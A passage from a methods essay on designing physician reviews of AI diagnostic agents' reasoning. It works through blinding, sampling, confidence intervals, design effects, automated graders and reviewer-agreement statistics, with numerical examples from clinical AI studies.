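But the same table also supports telling reviewers the reference diagnosis, because reviewers who weren't told it approved 12 wrong diagnoses. Suppose a trajectory attributes a patient's forgetfulness and unsteady walking to Alzheimer's disease, and the argument reads well. The reference diagnosis is normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons can often treat. A neurologist who learns this will go back to the MRI report, find the enlarged ventricles and notice that the agent never mentioned them. Without the reference diagnosis, the neurologist might miss the omission.

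*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) offers a small test of this concern. It describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial and explains why. One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems without knowing the reference decisions. In eight of the comparisons, only the other system's decision matched the reference. The clinician still preferred VERDICT's explanation in five of them, preferred the other system's in two and called one a tie.

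These eight cases are weak evidence, partly because the reference is questionable. It was the majority vote of five language-model judges, and the clinician initially disagreed with it in 15 of 32 cases, so VERDICT may have been right in some of the cases counted as wrong. Even so, the result is consistent with the worry that a reviewer can prefer a well-written explanation of a wrong decision.

### Verdict, reveal, second verdict

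A review can get the benefits of both approaches by collecting two verdicts:

1. The reviewer reads the patient's record and writes down a diagnosis.
2. The reviewer reads the trajectory, marks its faults and gives a verdict, which the software then locks.
3. The organisers reveal the reference diagnosis.
4. The reviewer gives a second verdict and points to the passage that justifies any change.

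VERDICT's clinician followed the same order at the start, deciding each case from the patient's chart before seeing any system's explanation. This takes longer, but it protects the reviewer's own judgement. In *Do as AI say*, physicians made less accurate diagnoses after reading wrong advice, whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI system. A neurologist who reads the agent's conclusion first may be misled in the same way.

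The approval rate should come from the first verdict, which the reviewer gave without knowing the answer. The second verdict is useful for finding faults. A change from approval to rejection may mean that the reviewer had overlooked something, or only that the reasoning looks worse in hindsight, so the reviewer has to name a passage. Ignoring enlarged ventricles is a fault whatever the diagnosis turns out to be, but "it should have thought of hydrocephalus" could be hindsight.

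In the VERDICT study, the clinician agreed with the reference decision in 17 of 32 cases (53%) before seeing it. The clinician then reviewed the other 15 cases again, with access to the reference decision, the reasoning of the five judges and up to three system explanations that supported the reference decision. The clinician changed four decisions to match the reference, kept one and called ten cases ambiguous. This raised agreement to 66% if ambiguous cases count as disagreement, or 97% if they count as agreement.

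Two features of this procedure help to explain the rise. First, the clinician reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could not fall. A neurology review should show reviewers the reference diagnosis for every case, including those where they already agreed with it. Second, the clinician had been told to treat anything missing from the chart as not established, whereas the judges allowed some missing facts to wait until the patient's screening visit. The reveal exposed this mismatch, which better instructions could have prevented.

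### Scores, colleagues' verdicts and the choice of cases

Reviewers who see a program's score may follow it. This is a drawback of *MamaReason*, where the clinicians could see the automatic verdict. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), two neuroradiologists graded 60 steps of AI reasoning about brain MRI scans without seeing each other's grades or those of an automatic judge. The judge caught only about half of the steps that each neuroradiologist marked as having a critical error (48% for one and 54% for the other). If the neuroradiologists had seen the judge's grades first, they might have passed some of the errors it missed.

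The organisers can hide any separate confidence score that the software displays but leave in the confidence that an agent states within its trajectory. "Mild cognitive impairment, medium confidence" is part of the conclusion, and a reviewer should be able to object that the evidence justifies less confidence.

Hiding colleagues' verdicts matters because having several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the veto example, three reviewers who each notice 60% of critical errors could together stop 94% of the faulty trajectories if they worked independently, but only 60% if two of them copied the third. The drawback of hiding verdicts is that two people can misread the same instruction for the whole study without finding out. Practice cases, which the reviewers discuss before starting the real ones, reduce this risk.

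How many faulty trajectories a reviewer expects can also sway a verdict. Suppose that an awkward phrase is three times as common in faulty trajectories as in sound ones. By the odds formula used for weighting findings, a reviewer who thinks that 10% of the sample is faulty should put the probability of a fault at 25% after reading the phrase, while one who has heard that half the sample is faulty should put it at 75%. The organisers can tell reviewers that some trajectories may contain faults without saying how many, and publish the proportion afterwards.

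Cases are harder to hide from a reviewer who helped write them. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, the neuromuscular specialist who scored the outputs had revised 22 of the 36 cases, partly to set their difficulty, so she may have scored answers to cases whose pitfalls she had helped design.

### How the text gives away its source

Reviewers can still guess whether a human or an AI wrote something when the label is removed. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, some participants suspected AI involvement because a comment looked too polished, generic or uniform, even when its label named a human. Others inferred a human author from typing errors or emotional language.

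Researchers often adjust the style of AI-written text so that reviewers can't easily recognize it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) removed bullet points from AI-written psychological advice before clinicians compared it with advice by experts. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) designed their system, CaBot, to discuss difficult cases in the style of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave it two published discussions to imitate and discouraged it from using bullet points and concluding sections.

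A language model can also rewrite every text to fit one template. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) did this with management plans. Rewriting removes more clues, but it can change the reasoning under review. Suppose an agent writes, "Hippocampal atrophy. Amyloid scan negative. Diagnosis: Alzheimer's disease." The rewritten version reads, "Although the amyloid scan was negative, the hippocampal atrophy supports Alzheimer's disease." The word "although" suggests that the agent noticed the conflict and weighed it, but nothing in the original shows this. A reviewer might then approve a step that the rewriting model added. Rewriting can also remove a "possibly" or hide a contradiction.

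When VERDICT's developers had a model rewrite explanations for their language-model judges, they guarded against this by telling it to add no clinical inferences. The model may not always comply, so someone outside the panel should compare the original and rewritten versions, checking each finding, number, expression of doubt and linking word. It is safer still to remove only headings, bullet points and system names. Reviewers could also judge some trajectories in their original form, to show whether the editing changes the approval rate.

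A template cannot hide differences in content. VERDICT's explanations list their assumptions and what would change the decision, and the clinician rated them more actionable than one competitor's in all 16 comparisons. The clinician was a coauthor who knew the aims of the research and could have recognised VERDICT's explanations by these features.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

The simplest test is to ask reviewers who or what they think wrote each text, with "don't know" as an option. Bang's blinding index, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2004, summarises the answers for each source:

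index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, −1 if every guess is wrong, and about 0 if reviewers guess at random. "Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) give ±0.2 as a strict cut-off for successful blinding and ±0.3 as a looser one, but describe both as ad hoc.

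The index needs to be calculated separately for each source because reviewers may favour one answer. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analyse, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received the sham treatment also thought it was real, giving an index of (2 − 19)/21 = −0.81. The patients could hardly tell the treatments apart, since nearly all of them thought theirs was real. Neurologists who have agreed to take part in an AI study might similarly answer "AI" every time. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that, under perfect blinding, people choose both answers equally often.

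Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, used the index in a trial on brain scans of newborn babies. Three senior radiologists received diagnostic material that came at random from either an AI system or a junior radiologist. They guessed the source correctly 407 times and incorrectly 378 times, and were unsure 734 times. The published indices are 0.007 for the AI system and −0.031 for the junior radiologists. The minus sign is probably an error, because there were 29 more correct guesses than incorrect ones, which fits the formula only if the second index is +0.031. Either way, both values are close to zero. Blinding was easier here than it would be for written reasoning, because ultrasound images and a diagnosis leave little room for a recognisable writing style.

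Reviewers may still consider who wrote a text when the index is near zero. The 43 clinicians in the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues identified the author correctly 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance. But they rated the scientific quality of texts they attributed to an expert at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for those they attributed to AI. They may have marked down what they took for AI writing, or assumed that the better texts came from experts. In either case, their guesses were about as likely to help one source as the other, so the comparison between the two is reasonably fair.

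Five physicians evaluating CaBot read 31 pairs of texts, each with one text by CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed the case in the journal. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%). The two trials in a pair are not independent, because a reviewer who decides that one text is by AI has also decided that the other is by the expert. This leaves 31 separate guesses, of which eight were right, 22 were wrong and one was "unsure". The index is therefore (8 − 22)/31 = −0.45 for each source. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct guesses is about 14% to 43%, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

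The physicians identified the source of the texts correctly less often than they would have by guessing, so they saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Buckley and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the physicians could not distinguish the texts. One of the physicians noted "human speech patterns" in a text by CaBot and "AI speech patterns" in the expert's text for the same case. The physicians also rated CaBot's texts higher than the experts' texts. If they favoured human authors, their mistaken belief would have raised CaBot's scores. They may also have thought CaBot's texts were better and concluded that a human had written them.

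The way a study summarises the guesses can hide this pattern. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians tried to pick out the AI-written case report in each of five pairs, and 26 (81.3%) were right three times or fewer. Tossing a coin would give the same figure, since the chance of at most three heads in five tosses is 26/32. But a clinician who was wrong all five times would also count among the 26. Reporting how many answers were right, wrong and unsure for each source avoids the problem.

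It also matters when the organisers ask reviewers to guess the source. Lin and colleagues had the radiologists guess before making their own diagnosis, which drew attention to authorship just before the judgement that the blinding was meant to protect. If reviewers guess after giving their verdict, they may base the guess on how good they found the text, but the guess can't influence the verdict.

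## Which cases should be reviewed, and how many?

Blinding protects each verdict from bias, but the approval rate also depends on which trajectories the reviewers receive. In an invented example, a system diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and neurologists approve 95% of the trajectories that reach a correct diagnosis and 50% of those that reach a wrong one.

| Sample of 100 trajectories | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Approval rate |
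|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 20 | 86% |
| Enriched for errors | 50 | 50 | 72.5% |
| Correct diagnoses only | 100 | 0 | 95% |

Only the random sample estimates how often neurologists would approve the system's ordinary output. If a later version of the system were right in 40% of cases, the approval rate in a random sample would fall to 68%, but the rate in a sample of correct diagnoses would still be 95%.

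### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. Hou and colleagues drew a simple random sample of 100 cases from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort, to test whether their system helped doctors diagnose patients. Random selection supports conclusions only about the group that the cases came from. Each case included an MRI scan, cognitive tests, biological samples and an assessment of daily functioning, and many patients in an ordinary clinic would lack at least one of these.

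If an agent works through each case several times, the organisers should draw patients at random and then draw one trajectory at random for each patient. The two conflicting trajectories that He and colleagues describe still represent only one patient. Picking the most convincing trajectory for each patient would inflate the approval rate.

The sample should also include cases in which the system gives no usable answer. Suppose it refuses to diagnose 10 of 100 patients and neurologists approve 81 of the other 90 trajectories. The approval rate is 81% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the organisers leave them out. *BrainTRACE*, which tests models on brain MRI scans, keeps refusals and malformed answers in the total.

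The main weakness of a random sample is that it may contain few patients with rare diseases. If 2% of a clinic's patients have a particular disease, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

### Samples stratified by disease and difficulty

The organisers can divide the cases into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each to make sure that rare diseases are included. The overall approval rate is then the average of the strata's approval rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the clinic's patients. For example, neurologists might review 50 cases from each of three strata.

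| Stratum | Share of patients | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Alzheimer's disease | 60% | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Other common causes | 30% | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Rare causes | 10% | 30 of 50 | 60% |

The weighted rate is 0.6 × 92% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%. Dividing all approvals by all cases gives 116 of 150, or 77%, which is lower because rare causes make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the patients. A study that reports only the 77% understates the approval rate the system would get in this clinic.

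The organisers can stratify by difficulty in the same way, as long as they define it without looking at the system's answers. For example, they could separate typical from atypical symptoms, or complete records from records with missing tests. If they classify cases as difficult because the system got them wrong, the sample will be enriched for errors.

*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* instead stratified its sample by an automatic quality score. Three doctors scored trajectories from each quality level, and their scores rose with the level. This design can test whether an automatic score matches doctors' opinions, but it gives an approval rate for ordinary output only if each level is weighted by how common it is in that output.

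### Samples enriched for errors

Reviewers learn more about how a system fails if they see many failures. In the epilepsy study, two paediatric neurologists accepted or rejected a model's output on a sample enriched for errors.

An overall approval rate can still be calculated from an enriched sample. In the first example, neurologists approved 95% of the correct cases and 50% of the wrong ones, and weighting these rates by the system's 80% accuracy gives the same 86% overall. But this works only if the organisers chose cases at random within each group. If they chose the errors that looked most interesting, the 50% applies only to errors of that kind, and no weighting can correct it.

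### Samples of correct answers only

*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and consults specialists before it makes a diagnosis. The cases come from published reports of rare diseases in many branches of medicine. The agent correctly diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 test cases.

For the physician review, the researchers sampled 200 trajectories whose diagnoses an automated evaluator had judged correct or largely correct. Two senior physicians, who could see the reference diagnoses, scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on three criteria.

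| Criterion | Average score | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted the findings correctly | 4.33 | 79.0% | 4.0% |
| Considered reasonable alternatives and took account of new evidence | 4.06 | 72.0% | 5.5% |
| Cited only findings it had actually received | 4.39 | 83.0% | 6.0% |

Of the 200 trajectories, 134 (67%) scored at least 4 on all three criteria, and 18 (9%) scored 1 or 2 on at least one. So a third of the trajectories scored below 4 on at least one criterion, even though the agent reached the right diagnosis in all of them.

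These scores don't cover the reasoning behind wrong answers, which were the majority. If the accepted trajectories represent the 37.1% of cases that the agent got right, between 25% and 88% of all its trajectories would score at least 4 on every criterion. The share would be 25% (0.371 × 67%) if physicians gave none of the other trajectories such scores, and 88% if they gave them to all.

The selection also depends on the automated evaluator, which can make mistakes. Zhan and colleagues tested several language models as evaluators on the pairs of diagnoses that the models disagreed about most. The two models they adopted matched the reference grade, which combined physicians' and models' opinions, in 46% and 51% of 139 pairs. The researchers picked these pairs for their difficulty, so the evaluators probably do better on ordinary ones.

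Reviewing a sample of correct answers can still show how often a system is right for poor reasons. In the same study, the language model GPT-4o diagnosed 37.9% of cases correctly, but correct diagnoses made after it had seen at least half of the available test results made up only 25.7% of cases. About a third of the correct diagnoses counted in its accuracy figure were therefore made with less than half of the test results.

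### How precise is an approval rate?

Even a random sample gives a rate that depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Most textbooks give the 95% confidence interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. This formula fails in small samples. With 9 approvals out of 10, the interval extends to 109%, and with 10 out of 10 it shrinks to just 100%, even though ten cases can't prove that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations for which they knew the true rate. With 100 cases, intervals from this formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer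 cases.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If neurologists approve 46 of 50 trajectories, p is 0.92. The centre is (0.92 + 0.038) / 1.077 = 0.890 and the half-width is 0.078, so the interval runs from 81% to 97%. The centre is below 92% because the formula shifts extreme rates towards 50%, especially when there are few cases.

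| Approved | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| 460 of 500 | 92% | 89% to 94% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Even 460 approvals out of 500 (92%) would not be enough to show that the true rate is above 90%. A result like the nine out of ten in *DepressionAgent* is compatible with a true rate of 60%.

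The interval accounts only for chance in which trajectories were sampled. For the TrustMed-RL review's result of 134 out of 200 trajectories, it runs from 60% to 73%, but this applies only to trajectories with accepted diagnoses. The range for all trajectories is far wider, from 25% to 88%, and reviewing more trajectories with accepted diagnoses would hardly narrow it.

The organisers also have to set the number of cases in advance. If they check the approval rate after every ten cases and stop when it looks good, they are more likely to stop when the rate is high by chance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes software for evaluating AI output, points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand.

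### How many cases does it take to rule out rare critical errors?

Suppose reviewers find no critical errors in 50 trajectories. If the true error rate were 6%, the chance of this result would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the data are just compatible with a rate of almost 6%. In general, when there are no errors in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is one-sided, and the two-sided Wilson interval for the same 50 trajectories reaches 7%.

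By this rule, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a single error. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing this test. If there is one error in 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and ruling out 1% would take roughly 470 cases with only one error.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every critical error. If they notice only 60% of them, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.6%, and ruling out that true rate takes about 500 cases in which reviewers find no critical errors. Few studies can obtain that many neurologist reviews, and finding no critical errors in a sample of 50 is weak evidence of safety.

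### Why several verdicts on one case are not independent

If three neurologists each judge the same 50 trajectories, the study has 150 verdicts. It does not have as much information as 150 trajectories with one verdict each, because a trajectory with an obvious fault will probably get three rejections. The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

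Here m is the number of verdicts per case and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same case. If ρ is 0, every verdict counts as an independent one. If ρ is 1, the second and third reviewers always repeat the first one's verdict and add no information. With three reviewers and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 150 verdicts carry as much information as 75 independent ones.

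If 138 of the 150 verdicts are approvals (92%), treating them as independent gives an interval of 87% to 95%. With an effective sample of 75, the interval is 84% to 96%.

Adding more reviewers per case soon adds little. With 50 cases and ρ = 0.5, five reviewers per case provide the equivalent of 83 independent verdicts, and ten provide 91. The total cannot exceed 50/ρ, or 100, however many reviewers are added. Reviewing 150 cases once each provides 150.

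The same formula applies whenever judgements share a source, such as several trajectories from one patient or several steps from one trajectory. In *MamaReason*, two clinicians produced 70 reviews of 35 cases, which came from only 25 pairs. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore clusters are too narrow. The standard correction for clusters also failed in small samples, so they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ.

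### When to add cases and when to add reviewers

For a fixed number of verdicts, the design effect makes it better to review more cases once each than fewer cases several times. Similarly, in another kind of rating task, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when raters scored a set of documents once than when they scored half as many documents twice.

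But preparing a case also takes time. Someone has to remove identifying details from the patient's record, check the reference diagnosis and run the system. If preparing a case costs C and each verdict costs V, the most efficient number of verdicts per case is

m = √((C/V) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose preparing a case takes an hour, each verdict takes 15 minutes and ρ is 0.5. Then m = √4 = 2. In 100 hours, one verdict per case yields the equivalent of 80 independent verdicts, two yield 89 and three yield 86.

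More reviewers are also needed if the study is meant to show what neurologists in general would think. In the invented example with ten trajectories, three reviewers approved eight, seven and six. If neurologists typically differ this much, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of three reviewers has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 6 points. Reviewing a thousand cases would not reduce that error. A single reviewer's approval rate describes only that person's standards, no matter how many cases they review.

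Some research supports far more ratings per case. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models based on seven data sets and found that, at a fixed total number of ratings, up to 100 ratings per item could make the results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for each rater's habits across items, which raised the best number of ratings per item from 9 to 20 on a data set about toxic language and from 40 to 100 on another.

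It can take many people to establish whether the public finds a comment toxic, because toxicity is partly a matter of opinion. Whether a scan was misread is less open to opinion, and no study will get 100 neurologists to judge each trajectory. For most reviews, a reasonable plan is to recruit at least three neurologists, have two or three of them judge each case, and use any remaining time to review more cases. If the study uses a majority rule or a veto, that rule determines how many verdicts each case needs.

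### Comparing two systems on the same cases

When two systems diagnose the same patients, comparing them case by case controls for how difficult each patient is to diagnose. Only the cases with different verdicts help show which system is better.

Suppose neurologists review both systems on 50 cases. They give both the same verdict in 39, approve only system A in eight and only system B in three, so A's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher. If the systems were equally good, each of the 11 split cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur 23% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

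Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare statistical methods. For yes-or-no results on fewer than 100 shared cases, he recommends a slightly less cautious version of this coin-toss test (the McNemar mid-p test) and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference. In the example, the interval runs from 4 points in B's favour to 23 points in A's favour.

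The required number of cases can be estimated from δ, the difference in approval rates that the study should be able to detect, and d, the share of cases in which the verdicts differ:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The number of cases is chosen to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference in approval rates, δ, at the usual 5% significance level. If the true approval rates are 90% and 80%, for example, δ is 0.10.

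| Design | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Same cases, verdicts differ in 16% of them | 124 |
| Same cases, verdicts differ in 26% of them | 202 |
| Different cases for each system | about 400 in total |

The verdicts on the two systems would differ in 26% of cases if approval of one were unrelated to approval of the other. If the verdicts differ in 15% of cases, the study would need about 470 cases to detect a difference in approval rates of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

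Small comparisons can easily favour the wrong system. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages. Picking the prompt that scored best on 20 random messages led to a suboptimal choice 43% of the time. With careful statistics, a 20-message test ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time, compared with 97% for an 80-message test.

### Stretching a small physician sample with an automated grader

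Because neurologists' time is scarce, some studies have a language model grade all the trajectories and physicians check only a small part of them. A grader can seem accurate and still miss many errors. In *BrainTRACE*, the grader raised no false alarms on critical errors by either neuroradiologist's standard, but it caught only about half of those each one marked.

The published figures imply that the grader flagged 15 of the 60 steps, while the two neuroradiologists flagged 31 and 28. A study that relied on the grader would have reported a critical error rate of 25%, compared with the experts' 52% and 47%. The neuroradiologists found critical errors in roughly a third of the 45 steps that the grader did not flag.

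There were no false alarms among the 29 steps that one neuroradiologist considered free of critical errors, but by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. That estimate assumes that the steps are independent, and all 60 steps in the study came from 10 brain tumour cases, with six steps each. If the correlation between steps from the same case were 0.5, the design effect would be 3.5 and the 60 steps would carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. Each neuroradiologist took about an hour to grade the 60 steps, so grading 100 cases would have taken each of them about ten hours.

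The pass rate also depends on the grader. On a separate set of 52 answers by GPT-5.4, a grader based on GPT-4o, from the same developer, passed 32.7%, while graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 15.4%.

Prediction-powered inference uses physicians' verdicts to correct the grader's bias. In its simplest form, it starts with the grader's approval rate on all trajectories, then adds the physicians' approval rate minus the grader's on a random subset. Suppose a grader approves 900 of 1,000 trajectories. Neurologists then judge a random 100 of the 1,000 and approve 84, while the grader approved 94 of the same 100. The corrected rate is 90% + (84% − 94%) = 80%. This is lower than the neurologists' own 84% because the grader approved 94% of their sample but only 90% of all trajectories, which suggests that the sample was better than average.

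How much the grader helps depends on r, the correlation between its verdicts and the physicians'. With n physician-graded trajectories out of N in total, Arawjo gives the effective sample size as

n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

The counts from *BrainTRACE* imply an r² of 0.31 for one neuroradiologist and 0.38 for the other. With a grader of this quality, 100 physician-graded trajectories out of 1,000 would be as informative as about 140 to 150 without the grader, a useful gain but far short of 1,000. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using.

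The correction works only if the organisers choose the physicians' cases at random and use other cases to develop the grader. Arawjo recommends at least 30 physician-graded cases for each system, and never fewer than 15. He also advises correcting the grader's scores even if it agrees closely with physicians. In a demonstration with artificial data, a grader agreed well with human raters but was biased towards long answers. Its scores, out of 25, showed no difference between a system's original answers and a shorter version. After correction with 15 human ratings per version, the shorter answers scored 1.4 points higher.

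This matters when comparing diagnostic systems, because one may write longer explanations than the other. For critical errors, neurologists can check every trajectory that the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. The random sample is the only way to estimate how many errors the grader missed.

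## Do reviewers agree, and do they notice faulty reasoning?

Neurologists' verdicts can correct an automated grader only if those verdicts are sound. Researchers can test this by having two neurologists judge the same trajectories to see whether they agree, and by including trajectories with a known fault to see whether they notice it. The second test is needed because two neurologists who both miss a fault can still agree.

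### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two neurologists review the same 100 trajectories. They both approve 90, and each rejects five that the other approves. Their 90% agreement offers little reassurance, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they don't read what they approve.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

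κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both reviewers kept their approval rates but gave verdicts at random. Each neurologist approves 95%, so by chance they would both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of trajectories and both reject 0.25%. That makes pₑ 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

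With the same raw agreement, kappa would be far higher if the neurologists rejected half of the trajectories.

| | Nearly all approved | Half approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 90 | 45 |
| One approves, the other rejects | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The last row shows AC1, an alternative to kappa by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average approval rate. With π = 0.95 this is 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess only on hard cases. If they approve 95% of cases, most were probably easy, and little of their agreement is luck.

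AC1 is useful for estimating how often a second reviewer would return the same verdict. Kappa is more useful if the review is meant to find faults, because it reflects whether reviewers single out the same trajectories. In the first column, the reviewers never single out the same one. Two neurologists who approved 95% of trajectories at random, without reading them, would have an expected AC1 of about 0.90, so a high AC1 is no evidence that anyone read the reasoning.

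A low kappa does not prove carelessness either. Suppose each reviewer independently rejects 80% of faulty trajectories and 5% of sound ones. Kappa is then 0.58 if half of the trajectories are faulty, 0.33 if 5% are, and 0.10 if 1% are, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in each case. When faults are rare, most rejected trajectories are sound, and two reviewers seldom wrongly reject the same one. Because of this "prevalence effect", kappa tends to fall as a system improves.

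A study should therefore publish how many trajectories both reviewers approved, how many both rejected, and how many each rejected alone. Readers can use these counts to calculate any agreement coefficient. They can also see how often a trajectory rejected by one reviewer was also rejected by the other, which the raw percentage of agreement doesn't show. If rejections are too rare to compare, the organisers can measure agreement on a separate sample chosen to include more errors.

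### Agreement in published reviews

*DepressionAgent* reports high approval but low agreement among reviewers. Majority approval rates were 90.0% (ten cases) and 91.7% (twelve cases), but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.161 and 0.180. The prevalence effect may explain part of the low kappa, but it is impossible to tell how much without the individual verdicts.

The five psychiatrists who rated 30 cases also agreed little. The intraclass correlation was 0.067 for the relevance of the evidence and 0.289 for the coherence of the reasoning. Most of the variation in the ratings therefore came from differences between psychiatrists or from noise, rather than from differences between cases. The correlations could also be low because the cases were similar in quality, but then the ratings could not show which cases were better.

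*MamaReason* gives enough detail to separate the prevalence effect from real disagreement. Two clinicians checked the same 35 cases for six faults. The AC1 values below are calculated from the published counts.

| Fault | Flagged by clinician 1 | Flagged by clinician 2 | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 94% | 0.00 | 0.94 |
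| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 89% | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Misweighted finding | 4 | 1 | 0 | 86% | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| Answer inconsistent with reasoning | 9 | 1 | 0 | 71% | −0.05 | 0.62 |
| Too little reasoning | 13 | 3 | 1 | 60% | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Repetitive reasoning | 15 | 12 | 7 | 63% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The first four faults are closest to logical consistency and weighting rationality. The clinicians flagged them 21 times but never flagged the same one in the same case. Invented and misweighted findings were flagged so rarely that even careful reviewers could easily have failed to overlap by chance. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the disagreement over "too little reasoning", which the first clinician flagged in 13 cases and the second in three, with one case in common. Random flagging would produce the same overlap. The clinicians probably had different ideas of how much reasoning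 is enough.

Reviewers agreed most about repetitive reasoning, possibly because the form had specific requirements for reporting it. They had to find at least three passes over the same possible diagnoses without new information, and provide a quotation as proof.

The clinicians also scored each case from one to five for clinical acceptability. Their scores were identical in 15 of the 35 cases and within one point in 29. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.203. If a score of four or five counts as approval, the first clinician approved 21 cases (60%) and the second approved 29 (83%), so the approval rate in a study with only one of them would have depended on which one it used.

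Oddly, the second clinician also gave high scores to diagnoses they accepted were wrong. The automatic verdict, which the clinicians could see, was "incorrect" for 25 of the 35 diagnoses, and this clinician disputed only two of those verdicts. At least 17 of the 29 high scores must therefore have gone to the other 23. Perhaps the clinician was scoring the quality of the argument, or thought the wrong diagnoses were close enough to be safe.

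*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, which describes a system called Deep-DxSearch, gives a very different figure. Three physicians scored 110 trajectories from one to four on five criteria. The study counted scores of three and four as positive. It reports "positive percent agreement" of 95.5% to 99.7% and describes this as a strong consensus.

The results don't include a formula for positive percent agreement, but the term usually means the share of one reviewer's positive verdicts that another reviewer also gave. This calculation leaves out cases that both reviewers reject and doesn't correct for chance. If each physician gave a positive score to 97% of trajectories at random, their positive agreement would also be about 97%. The published figures may therefore show only that all three physicians gave positive scores to nearly all trajectories. The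 cut-off for a positive score also hides disagreement between "good" and "excellent", which might have been considerable, since 59.1% of cases got the top score for correctness.

### Physicians reviewing physicians

Agreement is also low when doctors review each other's care, as hospitals have long asked them to do. In *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, Goldman (1992) examined 12 studies of this practice and concluded that physicians' agreement was only slightly better than chance.

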